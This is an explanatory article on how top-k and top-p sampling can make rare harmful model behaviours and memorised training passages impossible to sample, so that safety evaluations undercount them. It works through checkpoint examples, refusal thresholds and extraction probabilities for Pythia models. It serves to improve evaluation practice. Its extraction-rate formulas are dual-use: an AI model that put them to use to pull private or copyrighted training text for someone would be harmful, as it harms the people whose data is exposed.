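# How Top-p and Top-k Sampling Can Hide Rare Behaviours of Language Models

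## How top-k and top-p sampling choose the next token

Top-k and top-p sampling are two rules for choosing the next token, or piece of text, when a language model generates a response. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Both rules discard the less probable tokens and draw one of the rest at random. The resulting text usually reads better than text drawn from all the tokens, but the rules also affect measurements of the model's behaviour. Researchers usually measure how often a model lies or gives dangerous instructions by generating many responses and counting. A response that begins with a discarded token will never appear in the count, however many responses they generate.

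### From scores to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries or more. Given some text, the model computes one score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary. Scores can be any number, positive or negative, so a further step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

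$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. Because *e* to any finite power is positive, every token gets some probability, including tokens that would make the sentence nonsensical. The full distribution consists of these probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

Generation is a loop. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and goes on until it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

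$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if any one token has a probability of zero, the whole response does too. The softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, but the decoding method, which is the rule for picking the next token, can. The decoding method is separate from the model, and anyone who runs the model themselves can change it without altering what the model has learned.

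### Temperature and greedy decoding

The simplest method is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A given prompt therefore leads to only one response, so running it repeatedly can't measure how often a behaviour occurs.

Temperature keeps the element of chance but adjusts it. It is a number $T$ that divides every score before the softmax:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

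At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Temperatures below 1 shift probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and temperatures above 1 do the reverse. At $T = 0.5$, a token that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable, because halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities. At any positive temperature, the ranking of the tokens stays the same and no token's probability drops to zero. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$ because it would divide by zero. Raschka notes in an explainer on these settings that many programs treat $T = 0$ as greedy decoding by convention.

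### The two cutoffs

Top-k and top-p sampling do what temperature cannot: they set probabilities to exactly zero. Each is a cutoff. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps a group from the top of the ranking (the retained set, $R$), and rescales what it has kept so that the probabilities again sum to one. Hewitt, in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, gives the form that all such rules share:

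$$P'(i) = \begin{cases} P(i)/Z & \text{if } i \in R \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } Z = \sum_{j \in R} P(j)$$

The rules differ only in how they choose $R$.

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities. With $k = 1$, it is the same as greedy decoding.

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$:

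$$\sum_{i \in R} P(i) \ge p$$

Top-p sampling keeps the token that brings the total to $p$ or above. Because the cutoff depends on total probability, the number of tokens kept changes from one position to the next. It may be in the hundreds when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, or just one when a single token has most of the probability. In Hewitt's example from GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, the word "is" has more than 95% of the probability after "My name" at the start of a document, so top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$ can only choose "is".

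Top-k and top-p sampling give each discarded token a probability of exactly zero. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the filters in the Transformers library, which many researchers use to run models, replace the score of each discarded token with minus infinity by default. Softmax then converts that score to a probability of zero. The same documentation gives 5 to 50 as the usual range for $k$ and 0.9 to 0.95 for $p$.

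Most software applies temperature before the cutoff. For example, vLLM, a program for running models at scale, divides the model's scores by the temperature, applies top-k, top-p or both, and then draws a token. But the manual page for Debian's *llama-server*, part of a popular package for running models on one's own computer, lists a default order with temperature last, after a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.95. The order doesn't affect which tokens top-k keeps, because temperature doesn't change their ranking, but it can affect which tokens top-p keeps, because temperature changes the running totals that are compared with $p$.

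### One distribution under each rule

Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens, A to E, with probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. These numbers come from Raschka. A real vocabulary is thousands of times larger, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Temperature 0.5, no cutoff | 0.734 | 0.183 | 0.066 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
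| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.515 | 0.258 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.8, then temperature 0.5 | 0.746 | 0.187 | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |

Each value in the temperature row is the token's squared probability divided by the sum of the squares, 0.3408. Token E's probability falls from 3% to about 0.26%, or one draw in 380, so it will still appear given enough draws.

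Top-k sampling with $k = 3$ keeps A, B and C. Their probabilities add up to 0.90, so the rule divides each by 0.90. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.8$ keeps the same three tokens, because A and B add up to only 0.75 and adding C brings the total to 0.90. Raising $p$ to 0.95 also keeps D, since the first four add up to 0.97, but still excludes E. If A had a probability of 0.88, top-p with $p = 0.8$ would keep only A, while top-k would still keep three tokens.

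The last two rows use the same settings in opposite orders. Applying temperature first raises the combined probability of A and B to 0.917, which is above 0.8, so the cutoff removes C. Applying the cutoff first keeps C, and temperature then reduces its probability to 6.7%. Two laboratories could therefore both report "temperature 0.5, top-p 0.8" when only one of them could ever sample C.

The probabilities of the retained tokens also change. A has a probability of 50% in the full distribution and 80% under temperature 0.5 followed by top-p 0.8. A cutoff never lowers a retained token's probability at the position where it acts, because the discarded tokens' probability is redistributed among the retained ones.

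### Why the cutoffs exist

Both rules came out of attempts to make models write long passages that people would want to read. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, trained models on about 300,000 stories from an internet forum. Beam search, a standard method that looks for a text with high overall probability, produced short, generic sentences. Sampling from the full distribution now and then produced a very unlikely word, and the model then had to continue from a kind of mistake absent from its training data. They instead sampled from the ten most likely words at each step. The vocabulary for the stories had 104,960 entries, so the rule made all but about one word in ten thousand impossible at each step.

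A fixed $k$ fits some positions badly. Ten candidates are too few where hundreds of nouns would fit. Where only one word makes sense, ten are too many, and rescaling makes the bad candidates more likely. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p sampling as the fix in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method, and compared the results with human text. Among other measures, they used perplexity, which tracks how improbable a text is under the model. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to an even choice among 12 tokens at every position. Human text scored 12.38. Text sampled from the full distribution scored 22.73, and much of it was incoherent. Greedy decoding scored 1.50, and nearly three quarters of its passages ended in a loop of the same phrase. Top-k with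 $k = 40$ scored 6.88, which is too predictable. Top-p with $p = 0.95$ scored 13.13, the closest to the human figure of the methods they tabulated.

They blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together carry too much probability. According to Hewitt, much of this probability is a model error that comes from spreading a little over every token as a hedge. The problem gets worse with length. If the tail held just 1% of the probability at each position, a 200-token passage would have an 87% chance of including at least one tail token, and all the text after that token would be conditioned on it.

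The same paper contains a less familiar, early case of a cutoff distorting a measurement. Holtzman and colleagues wanted a score that combined quality with diversity, and they chose one that depends partly on the probability a model assigns to a text. Top-k and top-p sampling scored almost zero, although human raters liked their output, because a cutoff gives most tokens a probability of zero. To get usable scores, the researchers mixed a tenth of the full distribution back in. The published score of 0.97 for top-p sampling, the best in the comparison, is therefore for a sampler that could still produce every token.

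GPT-2 is weak by present standards, and its tail may well have been worse than a current model's. Even so, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, describe top-k, top-p and similar rules as widely used. They add that models given further training after the initial stage, as chatbots are, tend to concentrate their probability on a few tokens, so few survive a cutoff at each step. If that holds generally, an ordinary setting such as $p = 0.95$ removes more alternatives from a modern chatbot than it did from GPT-2.

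### Two ways to measure zero

Researchers usually measure how often a model does something by sampling responses and having a person or another program mark the ones that show the behaviour. The share of marked responses is the behaviour rate, which some call the measured propensity. A rate of zero can have two causes.

It may be a sampling zero: the behaviour was possible, and by chance did not occur. Statistics has a standard way of handling this. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no case in $n$ independent samples is $(1-r)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $r$ gives

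$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without a single complication, for series of more than 30 patients. For a language model, 1,000 responses without an occurrence put the rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and 10,000 put it below 0.03%.

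A count of zero may also be a structural zero, meaning that the sampler cannot produce the behaviour at all. Suppose that, in the five-token example, token E always leads to a harmful answer and no other token does. The rate of harmful answers in the full distribution is then 3%, so 1,000 samples from it would contain about 30. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$ would produce none, even in a million samples. An evaluator who applies the rule of three to 1,000 top-p samples gets an upper limit of 0.3%. That limit is correct for the top-p sampler, where the rate is exactly zero, but the rate in the full distribution is ten times higher than the limit.

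At temperature 0.5 with no cutoff, the model gives the same harmful answer 0.26% of the time, and 1,000 samples would miss it about 7% of the time. An evaluator who missed it would also report no cases in 1,000 and the same limit of 0.3%, and could not tell from the responses that no cutoff had been used. More sampling would soon correct this result, but it would never correct the one obtained with the cutoff.

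Real behaviours are harder to block than this one, because a harmful answer can begin in many ways. Its rate is a structural zero only if the cutoff blocks all of them, at the first token or later. If a company serves its model with the same cutoff the evaluator used, the zero is accurate for that company's users, at least on the prompts tested.

This becomes a problem when someone runs the model with other settings or trains it further. Developers often compare behaviour rates between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If two checkpoints both show a structural zero, the measured rate is zero for both, even though the behaviour's probability in the full distribution may have doubled or halved between them.

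## A worked example with one behaviour at eight checkpoints

Suppose fine-tuning is slowly making a chatbot more willing to answer one harmful request. The developer saves eight checkpoints and measures the behaviour rate at each. The example is constructed, so every measured rate can be compared with the exact probability behind it.

The model's response can open with only two tokens. After the refusal token it always declines, and after the behaviour token it always gives the harmful answer. Let $q$ be the probability of the behaviour token in the full distribution. The odds of the behaviour are $q/(1-q)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

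$$x = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With two tokens, the log-odds equal the behaviour token's score minus the refusal token's score. They start at −6 and rise by 1 from each checkpoint to the next, so each step multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7. The table gives the exact rates that an unlimited number of samples would produce.

| Checkpoint | Log-odds | Full distribution | T = 0.7, no cutoff | Top-p 0.9, T = 1 | Top-p 0.8, T = 0.7 |
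|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 0.25% | 0.019% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 | 0.67% | 0.079% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 | 1.8% | 0.33% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | 4.7% | 1.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 11.9% | 5.4% | 11.9% | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 26.9% | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | +1 | 73.1% | 80.7% | 73.1% | 100% |

A developer who drew 1,000 responses from the full distribution at each of the first four checkpoints would find about 2, 7, 18 and 47 harmful answers, which is plenty of warning. With top-p 0.9, the same four checkpoints produce none, and the fifth produces about 119. With top-p 0.8 at temperature 0.7, the model gives no harmful answers at the first six checkpoints, then gives them half the time at the seventh and every time at the eighth.

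Without a cutoff, a count of zero at temperature 0.7 can only be a sampling zero, meaning the behaviour was possible but didn't appear in the sample. At checkpoint 1, about one response in 5,300 shows the behaviour, so 1,000 samples would miss it 83% of the time. By checkpoint 4, 1,000 samples would contain about 14 harmful answers.

### The entry threshold

When the refusal token is the more probable of the two, top-p keeps the behaviour token only if the refusal token's probability is below $p$. At temperature 1 this means $1-q < p$, or $q > 1-p$. With $p = 0.9$, the behaviour token's probability must exceed 10%, a threshold it crosses between checkpoints 4 and 5.

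A temperature other than 1 changes the calculation. Dividing the scores by $T$ divides the log-odds by $T$, which raises the odds to the power $1/T$. The refusal token falls short of $p$ when the behaviour's new odds exceed $(1-p)/p$:

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/T} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Raising both sides to the power $T$ and solving for $q$ gives the entry threshold, the full-distribution probability above which the behaviour token joins the retained set:

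$$q > \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{T}$$

The formula holds when $p$ is at least 0.5. When $p$ is smaller, the leading token always reaches $p$ by itself, so the threshold stays at 50%.

| Top-p | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.95 | 5.0% | 11.3% | 18.7% |
| 0.9 | 10.0% | 17.7% | 25.0% |
| 0.8 | 20.0% | 27.5% | 33.3% |

Lowering the temperature raises the threshold because it reduces the behaviour token's probability before top-p is applied. As $T$ approaches zero, $r$ approaches 1 and the threshold approaches 50%, where greedy decoding switches from one token to the other.

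The formula assumes that the software applies temperature first, as most does. By default, llama-server applies top-p before temperature, so the threshold is $1-p$ whatever the temperature. With top-p 0.8 followed by temperature 0.7, top-p would therefore not remove the behaviour at checkpoint 6, and its measured rate would be 19.3% there and 80.7% instead of 100% at checkpoint 8.

In the table's last column, checkpoint 6 misses the threshold by 0.6 of a percentage point. When the margin is that small, the computer's rounding can decide the result. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probabilities of the numbers language models give when asked for a random one. At temperature 0.7 without a cutoff, two machines running the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave nearly the same probabilities, with the most likely number between 1 and 30 at 57.9% on one and 58.1% on the other.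 With top-p 0.95, one machine kept 5 of the 30 numbers, which raised the most likely number to 79.9%, while the other kept 11, which raised it to 68.3%. This was the largest effect of a cutoff in the study, and at temperature 1 both machines kept 21 numbers. Still, a checkpoint close to the threshold could show a structural zero on one computer and a rate of 20% on another.

### How much of a jump the cutoff causes

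With top-p 0.8 at temperature 0.7, the measured rate rises from 0 to 50% between checkpoints 6 and 7. The model's actual rate rises from 26.9% to 50%, which accounts for 23.1 percentage points of the increase. Temperature adds 7.6 points because it lowers the rate at checkpoint 6 to 19.3% and leaves the rate at checkpoint 7 at 50%. The top-p cutoff adds the remaining 19.3 points by reducing the rate at checkpoint 6 from 19.3% to 0.

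The same division works for any first appearance. Let $q_i$ be the behaviour's probability at checkpoint $i$ after temperature, and suppose the cutoff hides it at that checkpoint but not at the next. Then

$$\text{measured jump} = \underbrace{q_i}_{\text{hidden until now}} + \underbrace{(q_{i+1} - q_i)}_{\text{change between checkpoints}}$$

Top-p can hide the behaviour only while $q_i$ is at most $1-p$, so the cutoff accounts for at most 10 points of the jump at top-p 0.9 and 20 points at top-p 0.8. The rest depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. If the developer saved a checkpoint at every 0.1 of log-odds, the 50-point jump would shrink to 21.7 points, but adding more checkpoints could never bring it below 20. When a single token decides the response, top-p 0.95 contributes at most 5 points to any jump, so a jump from 0 to 50% under that setting means the model changed a great deal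 between the two measurements.

Equal steps in log-odds are a simplification, though a fair one for the early checkpoints. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model's scores to make the desired next token more probable. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) derives how fast each score would move if training acted on the scores directly. The target's score would rise in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and every other score would fall in proportion to its own probability. With two tokens and the behaviour as the target, both rates equal $1-q$, so the log-odds grow in proportion to $2(1-q)$. That factor is 2.0 at checkpoint 1, 1.8 at checkpoint 5 and 1.0 at checkpoint 7. Checkpoints saved at regular intervals would therefore be about equally spaced in log-odds at first, then get closer together.

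In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) derive an equation for the gap between a correct word and a near-synonym that contains the same factor. They also found sharp jumps in a score built from the model's probabilities and traced them to the softmax, which can turn steady growth in the gap into a sudden change in probability. They tested only ten hand-picked sentences, but the softmax has the same effect here. In the full distribution, with no cutoff, the behaviour's probability takes four checkpoints to reach 4.7% and only three more to reach 50%, so a steep rise doesn't prove that a cutoff caused it.

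The log-odds grow differently under reinforcement learning, which rewards responses the model generated itself. In its simplest form, they are expected to grow at a rate proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is about 100 times larger at checkpoint 7 than at checkpoint 1. A behaviour trained this way could therefore stay below the threshold for a long time and then pass it quickly.

### The second cliff

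At checkpoint 8, temperature 0.7 raises the behaviour's probability to 80.7%. The behaviour token alone reaches the top-p threshold of 0.8, so top-p removes the refusal token. The measured rate is 100%, although 26.9% of responses drawn from the full distribution would still be refusals.

By symmetry, the refusal token drops out once the behaviour's full-distribution probability reaches $1/(1+r)$, which is 72.5% for these settings. The developer therefore measures 0% for any true rate up to 27.5% and 100% for any true rate from 72.5% upwards, and learns something about the size of the rate only between those values.

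With top-p 0.9 at temperature 1, the sampled rate is informative when the behaviour's true probability is between 10% and 90%. The table ends before the sampled rate jumps to 100%. A ninth checkpoint with log-odds of +2 would show a sampled rate of 88.1%. A tenth, at +3, would show 100%, although the full distribution would still contain 4.7% refusals.

This cliff matters when someone wants to know whether fine-tuning has wiped out a safeguard. A rate of 100% over 10,000 responses doesn't prove that it has, because truncated sampling can hide refusals that remain in the full distribution. A developer who then tried to train the refusals back in would see no progress until the refusals' share of the full distribution rose above 27.5%, and might give up on a method that was working.

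### The most a cutoff can hide

Real vocabularies have far more than two tokens, but a discarded token's probability still has firm limits. Under top-p, the retained tokens have a total probability of at least $p$, so the discarded tokens together have at most $1-p$. As Hewitt also notes, no single discarded token can have more than that.

Under top-k, each of the $k$ retained tokens is at least as probable as any discarded one. If a discarded token has probability $b$, then it and the $k$ tokens above it total at least $(k+1)b$. That total cannot exceed 1, so

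$$b \le \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The limit is 2.4% for $k = 40$ and 9.1% for $k = 10$. A token can reach this limit only if it is exactly as probable as every retained token.

Both limits apply to probabilities after temperature. The top-k limit also holds for the full distribution, because temperature leaves the ranking alone. The top-p limit does not, because at a temperature below 1 a discarded token had more probability to begin with. To recover the full-distribution probabilities, one raises each tempered probability to the power $T$ and rescales. If $b$ is the discarded token's tempered probability and $p_j$ are the others, its full-distribution probability is

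$$\frac{b^T}{b^T + \sum_j p_j^T} \;\le\; \frac{b^T}{b^T + (1-b)^T} \;\le\; \frac{r}{1+r}$$

The first step holds because, for $T$ below 1, a sum of powers is at least the power of the sum. The second holds because $b$ is at most $1-p$ and the middle expression grows with $b$. The right-hand side is the two-token entry threshold, so the thresholds in the table above are also the most probability that top-p can hide in any single token, however large the vocabulary.

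Top-p removes at most $1-p$ of the probability at any one position, measured after temperature is applied. Top-k has no such limit. For example, if 100 tokens are equally probable, $k = 40$ removes 60% of the probability.

These limits also explain why a cutoff can erase a rare behaviour but barely change an ordinary test score. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) proves, for a top-k cut of the same form inside a model, that the cut shifts the distribution by exactly the probability it removes, so no set of tokens can gain or lose more than that. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that decoding settings typically changed the performance of chat-trained models by less than 10%, compared with up to 31% for models without that training. The settings therefore usually matter little for common outcomes in chat-trained models, but a behaviour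 with a probability of 4.7% can vanish entirely while the score changes by less than five points.

### Prompts with different thresholds

An evaluation normally uses many prompts, and a model is more likely to answer some than others. Suppose there are five prompts, whose log-odds of being answered are −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 relative to their mean, and training raises the mean by 1 per checkpoint. With top-p 0.9 at temperature 1, answers to a prompt start to appear in the samples once the model's probability of answering it passes 10%.

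| Mean log-odds | Full distribution, average rate | Top-p 0.9, average rate | Prompts above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.57% | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| −5 | 1.5% | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| −4 | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1 of 5 |
| −3 | 9.2% | 7.8% | 2 of 5 |
| −2 | 19.1% | 17.8% | 3 of 5 |

The average now rises in several small steps instead of one large jump. When one prompt crosses the threshold, the cutoff adds at most a fifth of 10 points, or 2 points, to the average. With hundreds of prompts, the steps would be too small to notice, and a plot of the measured rate would look like smooth growth from zero.

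The behaviour still seems to begin later than it does. Between means of −5 and −4, the true and measured averages both rise by 2.4 points, so the measured change is the right size. But the behaviour appears to be new at −4, when it was already present at −5 and grew two and a half times.

A varied set of prompts gives some protection against missing the behaviour, because the first prompts to cross the threshold are also the ones that produce the most harmful answers. At a mean of −4, the most susceptible of the five prompts produces 62% of all the harmful answers in the full distribution, and the cutoff does not remove them. Real prompts seem to be similarly uneven. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that each of many prompts would draw dangerous information from several Claude models. Many prompts had small but nonzero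 probabilities, often below 1%, and much of the risk came from the few prompts with the highest probabilities.

They calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer from $n$ prompts, each sent once, as

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - q_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the probability for prompt $i$. For the five prompts at a mean of −5 this comes to 7.4%. If users sent all five 100 times, it would exceed 99.9%. The evaluator using top-p 0.9 would calculate zero in both cases.

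Averages can also hide the problem when sampling pushes some rates down to 0% and others up to 100%. For the same five prompts at a mean of 0, with top-p 0.8 and temperature 0.7, the measured rates are 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100%, which average 50%. The true rates are 11.9, 26.9, 50, 73.1 and 88.1%, which also average 50%. The average is correct even though four of the five measured rates are wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar effect from temperature alone when they tested 100 malicious prompts. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied as the temperature rose.

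### Several openings for one behaviour

Treating refusal as a single token is close to how some models behave. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its response to harmful requests, usually as the start of "I'm sorry" or "I can't". If "I" had exactly that probability on a given prompt, top-p 0.95 would keep only "I". Answers to harmless requests open in more varied ways, and their most probable first token, "Here", had an average probability of only 0.26. If harmful answers vary as much, each opening gets only part of the behaviour's probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in multiple-choice tests, where "computer" and "PC" take probability from each other although they mean the same thing.

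Suppose the behaviour has five equally probable openings. With top-p 0.9 at temperature 1, the measured rate is still zero at the first four checkpoints because the refusal token alone reaches 0.9. At checkpoint 5, the refusal token has 88.1% and each opening has 2.4%. One opening is enough to bring the total past 0.9, so top-p discards the other four, and the measured rate is 2.6% instead of 11.9%. At checkpoint 6, top-p keeps four of the five openings, and the measured rate is 22.7% instead of 26.9%. The first jump is smaller than with a single opening, and top-p now underestimates the rate even after the behaviour starts to appear in samples.

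A low temperature makes this worse. It penalises small probabilities more than large ones, so it takes more from five openings of 2% than from one of 10%. With $m$ equally probable openings, the odds at which the first of them enters the retained set become

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > m^{1-T}\, r$$

where $q$ is now the total for all the openings. At temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.8, the threshold rises from 27.5% for one opening to 38.0% for five. For a hundred it is 60.1%. A model could then give the harmful answer in more than half of its responses under the full distribution and never give it under the cutoff. Real openings are unlikely to be so numerous and so even, but it is the reason the limit for a single token says little about a behaviour with many wordings.

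Variety among the refusals has the opposite effect. At checkpoint 4 the behaviour token has a probability of 4.7%. Suppose "I" has 87% and the remaining 8.3% is split among other refusal openings with about 2% each. Only "I" ranks above the behaviour token, and 87% is below the 90% cutoff, so top-p keeps both tokens and discards the other refusals. The behaviour then appears in 5.2% of samples, slightly more than its true rate, whereas in the two-token example it never appears at this checkpoint. The two-token threshold is therefore the worst case for a behaviour with a single opening, and the cliff may come at an earlier checkpoint or be lower.

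Researchers who read probabilities directly can add up the probabilities of the different wordings. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines the probability of refusal as a sum over a list of phrases such as "I cannot" and "My apologies". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) needed a sum for the single phrase "I can't", because two kinds of apostrophe produce two token sequences. That phrase covered about 88% of the refusals in the paper's data, so the sum would have missed the other 12% or so.

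### Behaviours that can start later in the response

The first token does not always determine whether a response is a refusal, so a cutoff that blocks every compliant first token would not necessarily block compliance. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates based on standard opening phrases with those from judges who read the whole response. For GPT-5 mini, the openings suggested a refusal rate of 32.8%, but the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, the openings gave too low a rate, 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because the model tended to begin its refusals conversationally.

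If a behaviour can start at any of $n$ positions, with probability $h$ at each one where it has not yet started, its rate over the whole response is

$$1 - (1-h)^n$$

The limit of $1-p$ applies to each position separately, so the total hidden across a response can be far larger. With $h$ at 0.5% at each of 100 positions, the rate without truncation is 39.4%, but the measured rate is zero if the model is so confident at every position that top-p 0.95 keeps only one harmless token. The jump in the measured rate can also be larger. If a behaviour has 20 possible starting points and its probability passes 5% at all of them at once, its measured rate under top-p 0.95 at temperature 1 would go from 0 to 64%.

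Such perfect alignment is improbable because a model's confidence varies from word to word, and a behaviour will usually pass the threshold at some positions long before others. Passing at one position is enough to end a structural zero, so complete zeros are less likely for behaviours of this kind than for those that depend on how the response begins. To find where a response can still change course, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) goes back to each token of a finished response and samples new continuations from there.

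The measured rate can still be far too low once it is above zero. Suppose that at 10 of the 100 positions the model's next-token distribution is spread out enough for top-p 0.95 to keep the harmful token, and that rescaling raises its probability there from 0.5% to 0.53%. The measured rate is then 5.1%, nearly eight times lower than the true 39.4%. More samples would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error, and because the figure isn't zero, it would give an evaluator no reason to suspect the cutoff.

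## Memorised text that top-k sampling can never reproduce

Most behaviours can take many forms, but only one sequence of tokens reproduces a passage word for word. If the cutoff discards any token in that sequence, the model can never produce the passage. The clearest published examples of a cutoff reducing an output's probability to zero therefore come from research on memorised training text.

A model has memorised a passage when training has given that exact passage an unusually high probability. Researchers care about this because the passage may contain private information or copyrighted writing, and a user may be able to extract it by getting the model to reproduce it. The usual test splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether greedy decoding continues with the exact suffix. When developers release a model, they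 often report the share of passages that pass this test.

### Extraction as a probability

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no for each passage. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced that answer with a probability. They used the first 50 tokens of a passage as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix. The probability $s$ that one sampled response matches the whole suffix is

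$$s = \prod_{i=51}^{100} P'(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where $P'$ is the distribution the sampler draws from, after any temperature and cutoff. Since $n$ independent attempts all miss with probability $(1-s)^n$, a user who wants a chance $c$ of at least one match needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-s)}$$

attempts. For a suffix with a probability of 1%, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of success. If $s$ is zero, the denominator is zero too, and no number of attempts is enough. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 responses to each prefix, and the observed results matched the calculated ones.

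One of their examples shows how greedy decoding can miss a text that the model, Pythia 12B, reproduces easily. Pythia is a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. The correct token ranked first at every position in the suffix except the 37th, where it ranked second. Greedy decoding took a different token there and never got back to the original text. Top-k sampling with $k = 40$ at temperature 1 kept the second-ranked token and had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole suffix. A user would need about six attempts on average, and 17 for a 95% chance of at least one success.

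The token that greedy decoding misses can carry the most important fact in the passage. Given the start of a Wikipedia article about a Japanese handball player, greedy decoding placed the player at the 1984 Summer Olympics. The year in the article is 1988, and top-40 sampling reproduced the correct suffix 9.09% of the time. In both examples, greedy decoding could never produce the correct suffix, but raising $k$ from 1 to 40 made it possible.

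### The extraction ceiling

Even with $k$ raised to 40, top-k sampling cannot reproduce most passages. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are part of Pythia's training data. Top-40 sampling extracted more passages when allowed more attempts, but it could never exceed the share of passages whose 50 suffix tokens all rank in the top 40 at their positions.

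| Model | Greedy decoding | Ceiling under top-k, k = 40 | Passages top-k can never produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.76% | 5.27% | 94.73% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% | 90.96% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% | 83.93% |

The ceiling for Pythia 1B comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), who reran the experiment for *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* and got the same results. They also noticed that the original code left out the token that marks the start of a text. Adding it raised the ceiling to 5.52% but lowered the greedy rate to 0.74%.

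With Pythia 2.8B, about 9,100 of the 10,000 passages had exactly zero probability under top-40 sampling. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ ruled out slightly fewer. Under plain sampling at temperature 1, all 10,000 had a positive probability. These models are small and old by current standards, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the same cutoff would limit how many passages any model could reproduce.

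Greedy decoding can also rank two models in the wrong order. Hayes and colleagues compared Pythia 1B with GPT-Neo 1.3B, a 2021 model of similar size trained on the same data. Greedy decoding extracted more passages from Pythia, but top-40 sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo, however many attempts they allowed. A developer who measured only greedy decoding would wrongly expect Pythia to leak more training data to users who sample. Greedy decoding counts a passage only if the correct token ranks first at all 50 positions, so it ignores near misses, and GPT-Neo apparently had more of them.

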